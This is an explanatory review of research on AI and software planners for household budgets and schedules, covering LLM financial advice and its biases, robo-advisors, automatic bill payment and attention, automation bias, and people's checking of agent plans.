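- **It recommended a great deal of saving.** To reproduce the advice, the economists' model needs a discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing wellbeing next year 3.4% more than the same wellbeing now. Most economic models assume the reverse. One possible justification is that people tend to save less than advisers tell them to, so a high target makes up for some of the shortfall.
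- **It relied on rules of thumb.** Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of the person's assets.
- **It cut spending too sharply after a job loss.** Income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even for people with plenty of savings to draw on. In the theory, spending barely falls.
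- **It let portfolios drift.** If shares rose and came to make up more of a portfolio, the advice usually left them there and dealt only with where to put new savings.

People's prompts caused part of the problem. When the economists used their own detailed prompt, which gave full financial information and asked for professional life-cycle planning, the discount factor fell to 0.99 and spending dropped less after a job loss, but the portfolios still drifted. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave broadly similar advice to GPT-5.2, so these patterns are not specific to one model.

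The advice also varied at random. When the economists submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended spending for the year typically varied by about $3,200 (the median standard deviation), so Ruth could get a noticeably different budget just by asking again.

### Who gets which advice

The economists repeated the simulation using prompts from one group of respondents at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns were the same in each run, so any difference came from the prompts and the answers to them.

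| Prompts written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less invested in shares |
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less invested in shares |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower saving |

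To find out why women got different advice, the economists added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. When the writer and the label were both female, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower than when both were male. About two-thirds of this difference came from what women wrote and one-third from the label alone. In a similar test, racial labels had no detectable effect.

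The part that comes from the prompts is not necessarily a mistake. Women more often mentioned safe investments such as certificates of deposit, and an adviser should take account of that if it reflects what they want. But they may just have mentioned the investments they had heard of, in which case they would benefit from hearing about the alternatives. The effect of the label is harder to defend, because gender is a poor guide to how much risk a particular person wants to take.

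People who know little about investing have more to gain from good advice, but they may also write prompts that lead to worse advice, so planners may not always help most where people plan worst. The differences in final wealth by financial literacy are small, though, compared with the difference between following GPT-5.2's advice and having almost no savings.

### What people do with the advice

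The simulated people in *AI Financial Advice* always followed the advice they were given. The results therefore describe the effect of following the advice, which may be very different from the effect of receiving it.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested how 400 employees in South Korea responded to pension advice. All belonged to workplace schemes in which members choose their own investments. They divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an AI system and could then change their allocation. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio did in a computer simulation, so both return and risk mattered.

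Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half a more conservative one from GPT-4o. The two models had received identical information. One put 30% of the money into the riskiest-rated product that it chose, and the other put 5% into the same product. To measure how much of this difference reached people's final choices, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale from the conservative recommendation, C, to the aggressive one, A. A portfolio *p* has the position

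a(*p*) = (A − C) · (*p* − C) / ‖A − C‖²

which is 0 at C and 1 at A. After adjusting for where people started, the average final position was 0.37 higher in the group that saw the aggressive advice. In other words, 37% of the difference between the recommendations ended up in people's portfolios.

Most participants took the advice as a suggestion about which way to adjust their portfolios. Eighty-one percent made changes, and almost all of them moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the distance. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

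Their choices did not clearly improve. Compared with the conservative advice, the aggressive advice raised the expected annual return by 1.2 percentage points but also raised its standard deviation, a measure of risk, by 2.1 points. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return above that of a safe investment per unit of risk, did not detectably differ. Choi and colleagues did find a small average gain in this ratio, but it disappears if the products' returns are modestly correlated rather than independent. Real investments often rise and fall together, so the gain is weak evidence that the advice helped.

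The experiment had no group without advice, and the models date from 2024. Better models might recommend better portfolios, but people could still move only part of the way towards them. Overconfidence seems to be one reason. Among participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, and only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. Participants reported these beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

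Following one round of GPT-5.2's advice in full would raise the average American respondent's share of wealth in equities by about 5 percentage points. The Korean participants, including those who changed nothing, made about 41% of the recommended change on average. If Americans did the same, the increase would be roughly 2 points. Advice repeated every year might eventually close more of the gap, but the Korean participants received it only once.

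Services that manage the money themselves avoid much of this problem. Choi and colleagues cite research by Rossi and Utkus in which robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, most of all for investors who had been poorly diversified. *AI Financial Advice* mentions early evidence that users of an AI-powered investment adviser had worse risk-adjusted returns when they intervened more. People may spoil good plans by interfering, or they may interfere more when an investment is already doing badly.

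### Points, essays and deadlines

The clearest results on planning time come from Falk Lieder's group, whose planner gives each task points according to its long-term value. Scientific American's *"Cognitive Prosthesis" Enhances Productivity* described a 2019 experiment in which 85% of people who used the tool finished all their tasks, compared with 56% of those who didn't. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist at Birkbeck who was not involved in the study, called the difference "quite impressive".

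Participants had ten days to complete five writing assignments. They earned $20 for finishing all five and much less otherwise. Some saw a plain to-do list, and others saw one that gave every task the same number of points. For the rest, the software calculated how much closer each assignment would bring them to the $20 and showed the result as either points or virtual dollars.

| To-do list | Finished all five |
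|---|---|
| Plain | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Same points for every task | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Calculated points | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| Calculated values shown as dollars | 24 of 26 (92%) |

The 85% combines the last two groups and the 56% combines the first two. The gap between these percentages is good evidence that calculated rewards helped. The evidence for points alone is weaker, because the difference between 22 of 28 people and 17 of 29 could easily be due to chance.

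The tool mainly helped people get started. Of those with calculated rewards, 87% finished a first assignment, compared with 60% of the others. Almost everyone who finished one went on to finish all five, with or without the tool. This fits the idea that present bias was the obstacle.

Another experiment tested whether the points helped people choose what to work on. Of the ten assignments on the list, five belonged to a project worth $20 and five to a project worth $1 that took about as long. With calculated points, 11% of participants spent time on the $1 project, compared with 33% with a plain list and 42% when the points reflected only the length of each task, so badly designed points may be worse than none. More people finished the $20 project with calculated points than with a plain list (42% against 35%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

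How the advice was presented also mattered. In a game about routing an aeroplane between cities, players had to accept short-term losses to reach a profitable route. Stars showing each flight's long-term value helped when they already included the immediate profit or loss. When players had to add the stars and dollars themselves, the stars did not significantly help, although the information was the same. A planner may therefore lose most of its benefit if users have to do even a simple sum.

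In all these experiments the researchers decided what the goals were worth, whereas Ruth would have to decide for herself how much she values a report and an evening with friends. Scientific American reported that the tool could then handle only short lists and that the group was still planning field experiments. Stojcheski and colleagues' later version can handle longer lists, but being able to calculate points for a real to-do list doesn't show that the points help people finish it.

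Few trials of scheduling assistants from 2025 and 2026 measure whether the assistants help people use their time better. Wijerathne and colleagues counted how often their calendar assistant carried out a command correctly, and Li and colleagues measured how well software predicted the choices of invented users. A planner could do well on both measures while its users missed as many deadlines as before. *Gamification Box* (2026) studied people doing tasks and found that personalised rewards made dull ones more enjoyable but didn't improve performance in the short term. The paper suggests that enjoyment might matter more when people have to keep going for longer, which is plausible but not yet shown.

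### When to expect a planner to help

A planner is most likely to do better than the person when its user and its designers agree on what counts as success. Everyone in the essay experiment wanted the $20, so the software could work out which task to reward. The pension experiment had no such agreement, because whether a bold portfolio is better than a cautious one depends on how the saver feels about losses. Neither model had that information about any particular participant. Much of the planning in an ordinary week also lacks an agreed measure of success. Ruth can easily tell her planner that the report is due on Friday, but she may not have decided how many evenings a month she wants to spend with friends.

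Measurable results help because they expose a bad plan. If Ruth's savings plan sets aside too much, her bank balance will fall, and she can see this without understanding how the planner went wrong. If a plan leaves her too little time with friends, she has no similar figure to check, and she might blame a vague loneliness in August on the heat.

Software is well suited to preventing errors of arithmetic and memory, provided that it doesn't make them itself. Ordinary code will add up a year of transactions correctly every time and find an insurance bill that Ruth has forgotten. Language models can still get the sum wrong, as happened in OpenAI's sample budget, so they are safer when they pass calculations to ordinary code. Errors of memory are also the ones people can most easily reduce on their own. The Zambian farmers needed only a board and some thumbtacks. A planner that prompted Ruth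 for each category of expense could combine her knowledge of the coming year with its record of the last one.

Temptation is different because better information may not change what someone does. Ruth can know what she ought to save and still spend the money on Saturday night. A planner is more likely to help if it acts for her, for instance by moving $500 on payday before she can spend it, or if it gives her some of the reward sooner, as Lieder's points do. But this assumes that she still wants to follow her earlier plan. She might break her dining budget because a friend has just lost her job and dinner matters more that night.

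## What automation does to attention

An automatic transfer of $500 to savings on payday keeps Ruth from spending that money on Saturday nights. When she made the transfer herself, she had to open her bank app, where she saw what was left from last month. People who move money by hand usually see their balance, though few do it for that reason. Now Ruth can look up her balance as easily as before, but she has no particular reason to. The same can happen with time. To fit a report into her week herself, Ruth has to see how full the week is, but she can accept a timetable made by software after only a glance.

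People can lose self-knowledge in this way even if the planner never makes a mistake and they lose no skill. Researchers have studied the effect mainly through utility bills and investment accounts, which leave long records of what people did. Those records don't cover calendars, so applying the results to how people plan their time is a guess.

### Paying for electricity automatically

*Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) tested whether customers use more electricity when they no longer have to look at the bill. Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* describes the data, which are billing records from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. They include more than 14 million monthly records for households and 3 million for businesses. Automatic payment programmes began around 2005.

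Sexton compared how customers' electricity use changed after they enrolled in automatic payment with how it changed among customers who didn't enrol, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If monthly use rises from 1,000 to 1,070 kilowatt-hours in enrolling households and from 1,000 to 1,030 in the others, the estimated effect of automatic payment is the extra 40 kilowatt-hours, or 4%. The increase of 30 that both groups share might be due to a hot summer. The method also accounts for lasting differences between customers, such as home size.

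He found that automatic payment raised household use by 4.0% and business use by up to 8.1%. Duke Today reports 4% to 6% for households.

The main weakness is that customers chose whether to enrol. Difference-in-differences can't separate the effect of automatic payment from other changes in a household at the same time. Someone who gets a better job might sign up because she no longer worries about overdrafts, and also start running the air conditioning more. Very few customers ever left automatic payment, which Sexton took as a sign that people weren't enrolling because of temporary changes in their circumstances, but a better job can last for years, so this doesn't rule out the problem. The records also show only how much electricity people used, so Sexton had to infer that they had stopped reading their bills.

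Sexton's explanation is that customers who don't see the price act as if electricity were cheaper than it is. A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that this may not cost them much. Suppose Ruth pays $150 a month and would use 2% more electricity if the price fell by 10%. If she uses 4% more after switching to automatic payment, she is acting as if the price were 20% lower. Her bill rises by $6. The first extra unit is worth nearly its full price to her and the last is worth 20% less than its price, so on average she overpays by 10% of the $6, or 60 cents a month. The convenience of automatic payment could easily be worth more than that. The loss grows with the square of the misperception, though, so acting as if electricity were 40% cheaper would cost her $2.40 a month.

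Sexton also studied budget billing, which spreads the cost of expensive seasons evenly over the year. Low-income customers who enrolled used 6.7% more electricity. One possible reason is that people can't learn much about a month's usage from a level payment, even if they look at it. But level payments also make it easier to afford heating in January, so some of these customers may have been cold before and deliberately used more.

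### When the paper bill still arrives

Many companies require customers on automatic payment to switch to electronic bills, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Lott (2017) could separate them in *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* because the main water utility in Reno, Nevada, let customers choose each independently. The data cover about 150,000 household accounts from 2003 to 2017.

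Customers who enrolled only in automatic payment, and so still got a paper bill but didn't have to act on it, used 2.3% more water afterwards, compared with other customers. Those who switched only to electronic bills, which came by email and still had to be paid, used 0.5% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that having to pay a bill does more to make people notice the amount than receiving the bill does.

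The increase took about four years to become clear. Lott argues that this fits inattention, because habits drift slowly when people aren't watching the cost, while a sudden change in circumstances should show up at once. Use also fell by almost 2% when people left automatic payment, although only about 2% of accounts did and the estimate is imprecise. Slow changes at home, such as children growing into teenagers who take long showers, could still explain part of the pattern.

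Lott also checked whether rising incomes might explain the effect by grouping accounts by home value. The estimated effect was positive in every fifth of the distribution and, if anything, largest among the cheapest homes. This makes it unlikely that the effect arises simply because rich, wasteful people choose automatic payment. It is weaker evidence against better jobs as the explanation, because people in cheap homes get pay rises too.

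During a drought in 2014 and 2015, the utility asked everyone to cut their summer use by 10%. Customers on automatic payment used about 6% more than other customers in those months, and Lott suggests that they had also stopped paying attention to the utility's messages. If so, automating a payment can lead people to miss other information as well as the price. For example, someone who no longer opens letters from the bank might miss a change in the interest rate on her savings.

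### A robo-advisor that sends alerts

Software can also make people check their accounts more often. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studies a robo-advisor that a large French asset manager introduced into workplace savings plans in August 2017. The robo-advisor asks employees about their attitude to risk, their financial knowledge and how long they plan to invest, then proposes how to divide their savings among the funds their employer already offers. If they accept, the software makes the changes, which they can undo at any time.

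After that, it emails them when their portfolio has drifted too far from the target. Suppose the target is 30% in shares and the threshold is five percentage points (the real thresholds are confidential). If a rising market takes shares to 36% of the portfolio, the investor gets an email suggesting that she log in, and the website offers to move her back to 30%, which it does only if she agrees. Investors received an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

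Bianchi and Brière found that subscribers logged in 0.28 more times a month than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of about one login a month. They also spent almost four more minutes a month on the site. Some of this came from the sign-up itself, and excluding the month people subscribed reduced the increase in logins to 0.14.

Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with "robo-curious" investors, who had started signing up for the service and then declined it. These investors make a better comparison than employees who ignored the offer because, like the subscribers, they were interested enough in their savings to begin. The two groups' logins had followed similar trends in the months before the subscribers joined.

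The increase may still partly reflect who chose to subscribe. By November 2018 about 190,000 employees had started the process and fewer than 15,000 had subscribed. Those who subscribed may have recently resolved to take their savings more seriously, in which case they would have logged in more often anyway. Similar trends beforehand can't rule this out, since a new resolution would only start to show when they subscribed. Comparisons with employees who had ignored the offer, or never received it, gave increases of 0.27 and 0.30, but have the same problem. Another estimate used the proportion of an employee's colleagues who had subscribed, which should depend less on the employee's own motivation. It gave a smaller increase of 0.16, though colleagues who talk about the service may also talk about investing.

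The evidence on alerts is stronger because market movements largely determine when they arrive. Bianchi and Brière worked out when the robo-curious would have received alerts if they had subscribed, using their portfolio at the time of the survey as the target. An actual alert was linked to about 0.3 extra logins that month. It also raised the probability of rebalancing (moving money between funds to get back towards the target) by about 29 percentage points. These results show that alerts work on people who chose to have them, and people who find such emails irritating probably wouldn't have subscribed.

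The extra attention was also narrow. Subscribers made more of the changes that the robo-advisor suggested, but about as many changes on their own initiative as before. When they rebalanced, they followed the suggestion about 85% of the time. Logging in to accept a suggestion at least gives an investor a chance to look at her portfolio, but the study did not test what subscribers knew about their investments. Frequent acceptance could also mean that they had stopped checking the proposals.

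Alerts worked least well when markets were falling. Subscribers acted on 22.5% of them during the two downturns in the data, compared with 48% at other times. People may avoid looking at their savings when they expect bad news, even if an alert prompts them to look.

### What the attention was worth

After subscribing, investors' annual returns, net of fund charges, rose by about 2.6 percentage points compared with those of the robo-curious. That is a very large gain, given an average return of 3%. Subscribers held about three percentage points more of their portfolios in shares, but this explains little of the gain. Even if shares beat safer investments by ten percentage points a year, the extra shares would add only 0.3 points to returns.

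To find out how much of subscribers' higher returns came from rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with robo-curious investors whose portfolios were already close to what the software would have recommended. Subscribers still earned 1.2 percentage points more a year. The robo-curious investors tended to move away from their original allocation, in some cases perhaps by buying more shares after prices had risen.

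The lasting benefit is probably smaller. The data cover less than four years after the robo-advisor's launch. The estimated gain also falls to between 0.5 and 1 point under the simpler assumption that each fund's expected return stays constant. Brière works for Amundi, the company whose plans supplied the data, although she and Bianchi declare no material interest in the research.

The comparison with full automation is less affected by selection because it compares outcomes for the same people. Bianchi and Brière calculated what subscribers would have earned if the software had rebalanced their portfolios immediately after every alert. The difference from their actual returns was only 0.025 percentage points a year according to the paper's introduction, and 0.054 according to its detailed analysis. Deciding for themselves whether to rebalance therefore cost the average subscriber almost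 nothing, though a few earned much less than they would have with full automation and a few earned much more.

Some of Ruth's tasks can wait longer than others. A portfolio can drift for a month without much harm, but if she takes a month to approve a rent payment, her landlord will complain that it's late.

### A robo-advisor that trades by itself

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studies a service from the American investment company Vanguard that leaves much less for the client to do. Clients talk to a human adviser and accept a plan, after which the software trades for them. The sample includes more than 55,000 people who had previously managed their own investments.

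At first these clients paid more attention. In the month the service began, they logged in on five more days than before, and in the next month on two more. By the sixth month the increase had shrunk to about one day, and after that they logged in less than before. After almost three years they were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month. Investors without the service logged in on an average of 4.3 days a month. The time clients spent on the site fell sooner, and eventually settled at about 30 minutes a month less than before they joined.

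Logins through the mobile app stayed higher throughout. The app shows clients what their investments are worth but isn't designed for detailed research. Rossi and Utkus conclude that clients remained aware of their finances and saved about six hours a year, worth roughly $450. The time saving is a benefit, but the data don't fully support the claim about awareness. A client who checks her total every week may not know how much of it is in shares, which she would need to know to judge how badly a crash would hurt her.

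D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied an Indian brokerage's robo-advisor, which recommended portfolios but left clients to make the trades. Clients who adopted it logged in more often.

| Service | What the investor still does | Change in attention |
|---|---|---|
| French savings plans | Accepts or ignores each proposed change | 0.28 more logins a month, measured over 15 months at most |
| Indian brokerage | Decides on and places the trades | More logins |
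| Vanguard | Accepts a plan at the start | More login days for about six months, then fewer |

These results suggest that attention tends to fall when software removes the step where a person sees the facts, and can rise when software prompts a decision. But the services had different clients, and the researchers followed them for different lengths of time. The French login data end in November 2018, 15 months after the launch, and Vanguard's clients were still looking more often than usual six months after joining. Some of the French increase might have faded too. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, because people chose to sign up.

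An AI planner can do both of these things on the same day. When Ruth approves her brother's present with a fingerprint, she sees the price. If she then pre-authorises all presents under $80, she may not see another price until the following year. But the French investors had to respond to about one alert a year, and an assistant that sends ten approval requests a day might get much less attention for each.

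### Recording by hand or automatically

Keeping a spending diary makes a person pay attention to each purchase. If Ruth wrote down each dinner, she would probably notice the third one in a week without adding anything up. But diaries are a chore, and people forget entries or give up, perhaps in the weeks when they spend the most. Bank records don't have this problem, so switching to them may improve the data, but it may also leave the person knowing less about their spending.

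Semi-automated tracking is a compromise in which software records what it can and the person adds the rest. A bank feed could supply the date, restaurant and amount, and Ruth could add whether she had enjoyed the evening or had just been too tired to cook. This takes a few seconds and makes her look at the purchase. It also gives the planner information that isn't in the transaction.

The farmers in Zambia did something similar with their thumbtacks, and it helped them remember expenses and save more. But no group of farmers received a finished breakdown of their expenses, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from doing the sorting themselves. In a useful trial, researchers would give some people a diary, some a semi-automated tracker and some an automatic record, then ask them all to estimate last month's spending without looking it up.

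### Whether a dashboard restores attention

A spending dashboard makes the facts visible again, but the person still has to open it and read them. The Reno customers on automatic payment still received paper bills at home, but many apparently didn't read them. Sexton had doubts about electricity displays for the same reason. He told Duke Today that for many customers "it may just not be worth their time" to follow prices, however they receive them.

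Displays can work, though. *Knowledge is (Less) Power* (Jessoe and Rapson, 2013) reports a field experiment in which some households received frequent information about their electricity use. These households responded much more strongly to temporary price rises and also used less electricity at other times. A survey suggested that people had learned something about their own use, and Jessoe and Rapson don't think the information worked by making prices more noticeable. A dashboard might have a similar lasting effect if it helped Ruth work out why her spending rises, for instance that she eats out most in weeks with late meetings, but it probably wouldn't if it only showed her a total in large type.

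Better information on an ordinary bill can help as well. Before two water utilities in the Reno area merged in 2015, only one printed its price schedule on customers' bills. Lott found that when the other utility's customers began to see the schedule, they cut their water use by more than 3%. The price per gallon rose once a household passed a certain level of use, which is hard to account for without knowing that level. Lott points out that seeing the schedule could also lead some people to use more, if they discover that they are well below that level. Paying attention again should make people's beliefs more accurate, but whether they then spend less depends on what they believed before.

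Unrequested messages reach people who don't open their dashboards. Bianchi and Brière cite a study by Lee in which an app's warnings about overspending led users to spend less, and another in which monthly text messages increased saving. Both results concern behaviour, so they don't show that people understood their usual spending any better. Someone can cut back after a warning without knowing how much she has already spent that month.

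That ignorance may cost less than a dollar a month on a single electricity bill. But Ruth also needs a rough idea of her spending to catch the planner's mistakes, such as the one in its savings estimate. She is less likely to remember her usual restaurant bill if she never has to look at it.

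## How reliance grows and checking declines

Ruth can look at her planner's proposals without checking them. On that Sunday in May, she read that a $450 limit on dining would save her $200 a month, saw nothing odd and set up the transfer. People who study control rooms and cockpits worried about this kind of lapse long before AI planners existed.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which can be harder than the original work. After about half an hour, even a motivated operator can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell when it is wrong. Someone who uses planning software because she finds budgeting difficult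 is in the same position.

Automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, overlaps with automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. Automation bias leads to two types of mistake. A person makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, as Ruth would if she didn't notice that her budget left out the car insurance. A person makes an error of commission when she follows the software's wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Ruth did this with the savings figure, even though the totals in the same reply showed that it was too high.

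### Students with a fallible co-pilot

The best-known figures on these errors come from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for a little over an hour. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker.

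Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed on 12 of the 100 events, giving no alert for six and a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
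| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid ignored all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. Yet the aid improved the students' overall score, because it helped with the 88 events it got right. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the aid would have remained useful until it was wrong about a fifth of the time. That calculation treats every event as equally important, which is reasonable for a simulator but not for a household, where missing a rent payment matters more than missing a magazine subscription payment.

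The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So a person can believe that a system often fails and still stop looking for its failures. Students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both types, but they were asked after the session and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

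Professionals make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire that they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, so they apparently knew the right procedure but didn't follow it.

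In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. They found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for attention, and simple practice did not remove it.

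The comparison with Ruth is imperfect because checking was harder for the students in one way and easier in another. They had ten seconds to find a mistake while also managing a joystick, whereas she has days to find one in her budget. But they only had to glance at an always-accurate gauge elsewhere on the screen, while Ruth has to open another app and do some arithmetic.

### More automation and worse recoveries

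Testing whether more automation makes these problems worse requires comparing aids with different degrees of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that made such comparisons. It used the four-stage scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. The degree of automation rises when software takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

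Higher degrees of automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse. They also tended to understand the situation less well, which would make it harder for them to take over.

The negative effects grew most clearly when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. For Ruth, that would mean moving from a planner that totals her restaurant spending to one that proposes a $450 ceiling. These results suggest that people can begin to lose track once software starts recommending what to do, even if it doesn't pay bills unsupervised and they still make every decision themselves. A person who sees only totals has to think about what they mean in order to set a budget, but she can skip that step when the software recommends one.

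Eighteen experiments are not many for locating a boundary like this. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. A household budget is simpler than a power plant, so this objection may matter less for Ruth. A bigger difference is that an operator has to take over a running process as soon as the software fails. Ruth can usually stop a transfer and think about it over the weekend, so her main risk is not noticing the failure.

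### Plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested AI planners more directly by giving 248 people a language-model agent as a daily assistant for six tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried out one action for each main step. The tasks were simulated, so nobody's money was at risk. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

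He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One group could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan. Another could intervene while the agent carried out the plan, by approving each action, giving feedback to get a new attempt, or choosing the action and filling in the details themselves. A third group could do both, and the last could do neither.

Before each plan ran, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. Their answers were right 75% to 97% of the time for the good plans, depending on the errand and the group, but only 3% to 27% of the time for the flawed ones. Across all six errands, they were right about half the time, as often as if they had trusted every plan without reading it.

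This makes people look somewhat worse than they were. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still completed the errand correctly in 66% to 78% of cases, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency errand is a better test. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Every attempt failed among people who could not edit this plan. Only 11% to 20% of them had distrusted it, although a tutorial had explained the rule. Even after the plan had run, just under half doubted the result.

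Being able to edit plans did not make people better at judging them. It helped a little with the currency errand, where the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also damaged correct plans. The success rate for setting alarms was 89% to 95% when people left the plan alone and 75% to 82% when they could edit it. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which was the right choice for half of the errands.

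Letting people intervene during execution did less harm, but it clearly helped only on the trip to Japan. There, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could intervene sometimes caught this. Their success rate was 22% to 23%, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Being able to intervene did not improve people's judgement of whether the errand had gone well. Across all six errands, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

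Participants who got involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the stage they had worked on. Those who could change nothing were the most confident, though they did no better. If the same is true of people planning at home, someone who just approves a budget may feel more confident in it than someone who has gone through it line by line.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025. Its success rates are a poor guide to current agents, which would make far fewer of these mistakes. People's tendency to trust a tidy plan will probably last longer, and Bainbridge's point about rare events suggests that they will check less carefully as mistakes become rarer.

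### Time that AI seems to save

People may also rely on AI because they misjudge what it saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a total of 2,691 participants. None of the tasks took more than five minutes to do alone. They included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message.

In the first study, people who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of them. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. For the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

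The second study compared predicted with actual times. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but those who used it saved only 7.5 seconds on average, a saving that could be due to chance. Predictions for working alone were accurate (99 seconds against an actual 94), but tasks predicted to take 43 seconds with AI took 86. Writing the prompt took longer than reading the answer, and on the easier tasks people with AI were ten seconds slower than people without it. AI made the tasks feel less effortful, though by less than people had expected.

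The third study tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Some participants had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. A third group, who had filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing the first two tasks, used AI about as often as those who had started alone. This suggests that using AI increased later use, not that working alone reduced it.

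Using AI also made people's beliefs about time less accurate. Those who had started with AI agreed less that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI for the later tasks took about seven seconds longer than people who didn't. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a seven-point scale and did not ask for new estimates in seconds, so the size of the error is unclear.

All of this happened in a single session. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have carried on with the method they had just used. The effect might be gone by the next morning. The participants also had little at stake.

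The result on time savings probably applies only in part to planning software. Typing a request took up more than half of the time people spent with AI, and a planner with access to Ruth's accounts and calendar needs less typing, so it may actually save her time. But if she judges the saving by how quickly the budget appears, she will leave out the time she spends reading it, answering questions about it and correcting it. She might then skip the reading, which would make her estimate of the time saved more accurate but also make her more likely to miss mistakes in the budget.

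### Giving an agent more to do

Evidence from people using agents in their own lives is much less rigorous. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. A language model labelled each post by what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer had got what they wanted.

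Ma and colleagues found in posts about the agent's autonomy that users kept expanding what it could do. One person was arranging a phone number and debit card access for the agent. Another, who had no coding knowledge, asked how to let it open programs and search the web without help.

This is only weak support for the idea that people delegate more over time. The theme comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts, so it does not show how common widening is. The researchers also could not follow individual users across posts, and people who post on Reddit about an agent in its first months are probably keener than most. In other posts, users set narrow limits before they started. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so it could not reach personal files. When people were disappointed with the agent, they often kept it but changed the underlying model or gave it less ambitious work.

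The posts give a better idea of why people might stop checking. Of the posts about whether the agent had done its job, 68% described a user who got what they wanted, compared with only 29% of those about supervising it. Some users complained that the agent asked permission for things they had already told it to do, and one thought the repeated requests meant they had set it up wrong. People who feel this way have a reason to approve everything in advance, even if their trust in the agent hasn't grown.

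### The proposed loop

Together, these findings suggest a possible feedback loop. Ruth's planner does well, so she trusts it more and gives it more to do. She then plans less herself and gets out of practice. Planning without it becomes slower and more unpleasant, so the planner looks better by comparison and she relies on it more.

The first part has some experimental support. Yu and colleagues showed that using AI leads people to use it more, at least over a few minutes. They did not test whether success causes this, because they did not compare an AI that worked well with one that worked badly. Use rose even though AI saved little or no time, so the loop may not need real success to start.

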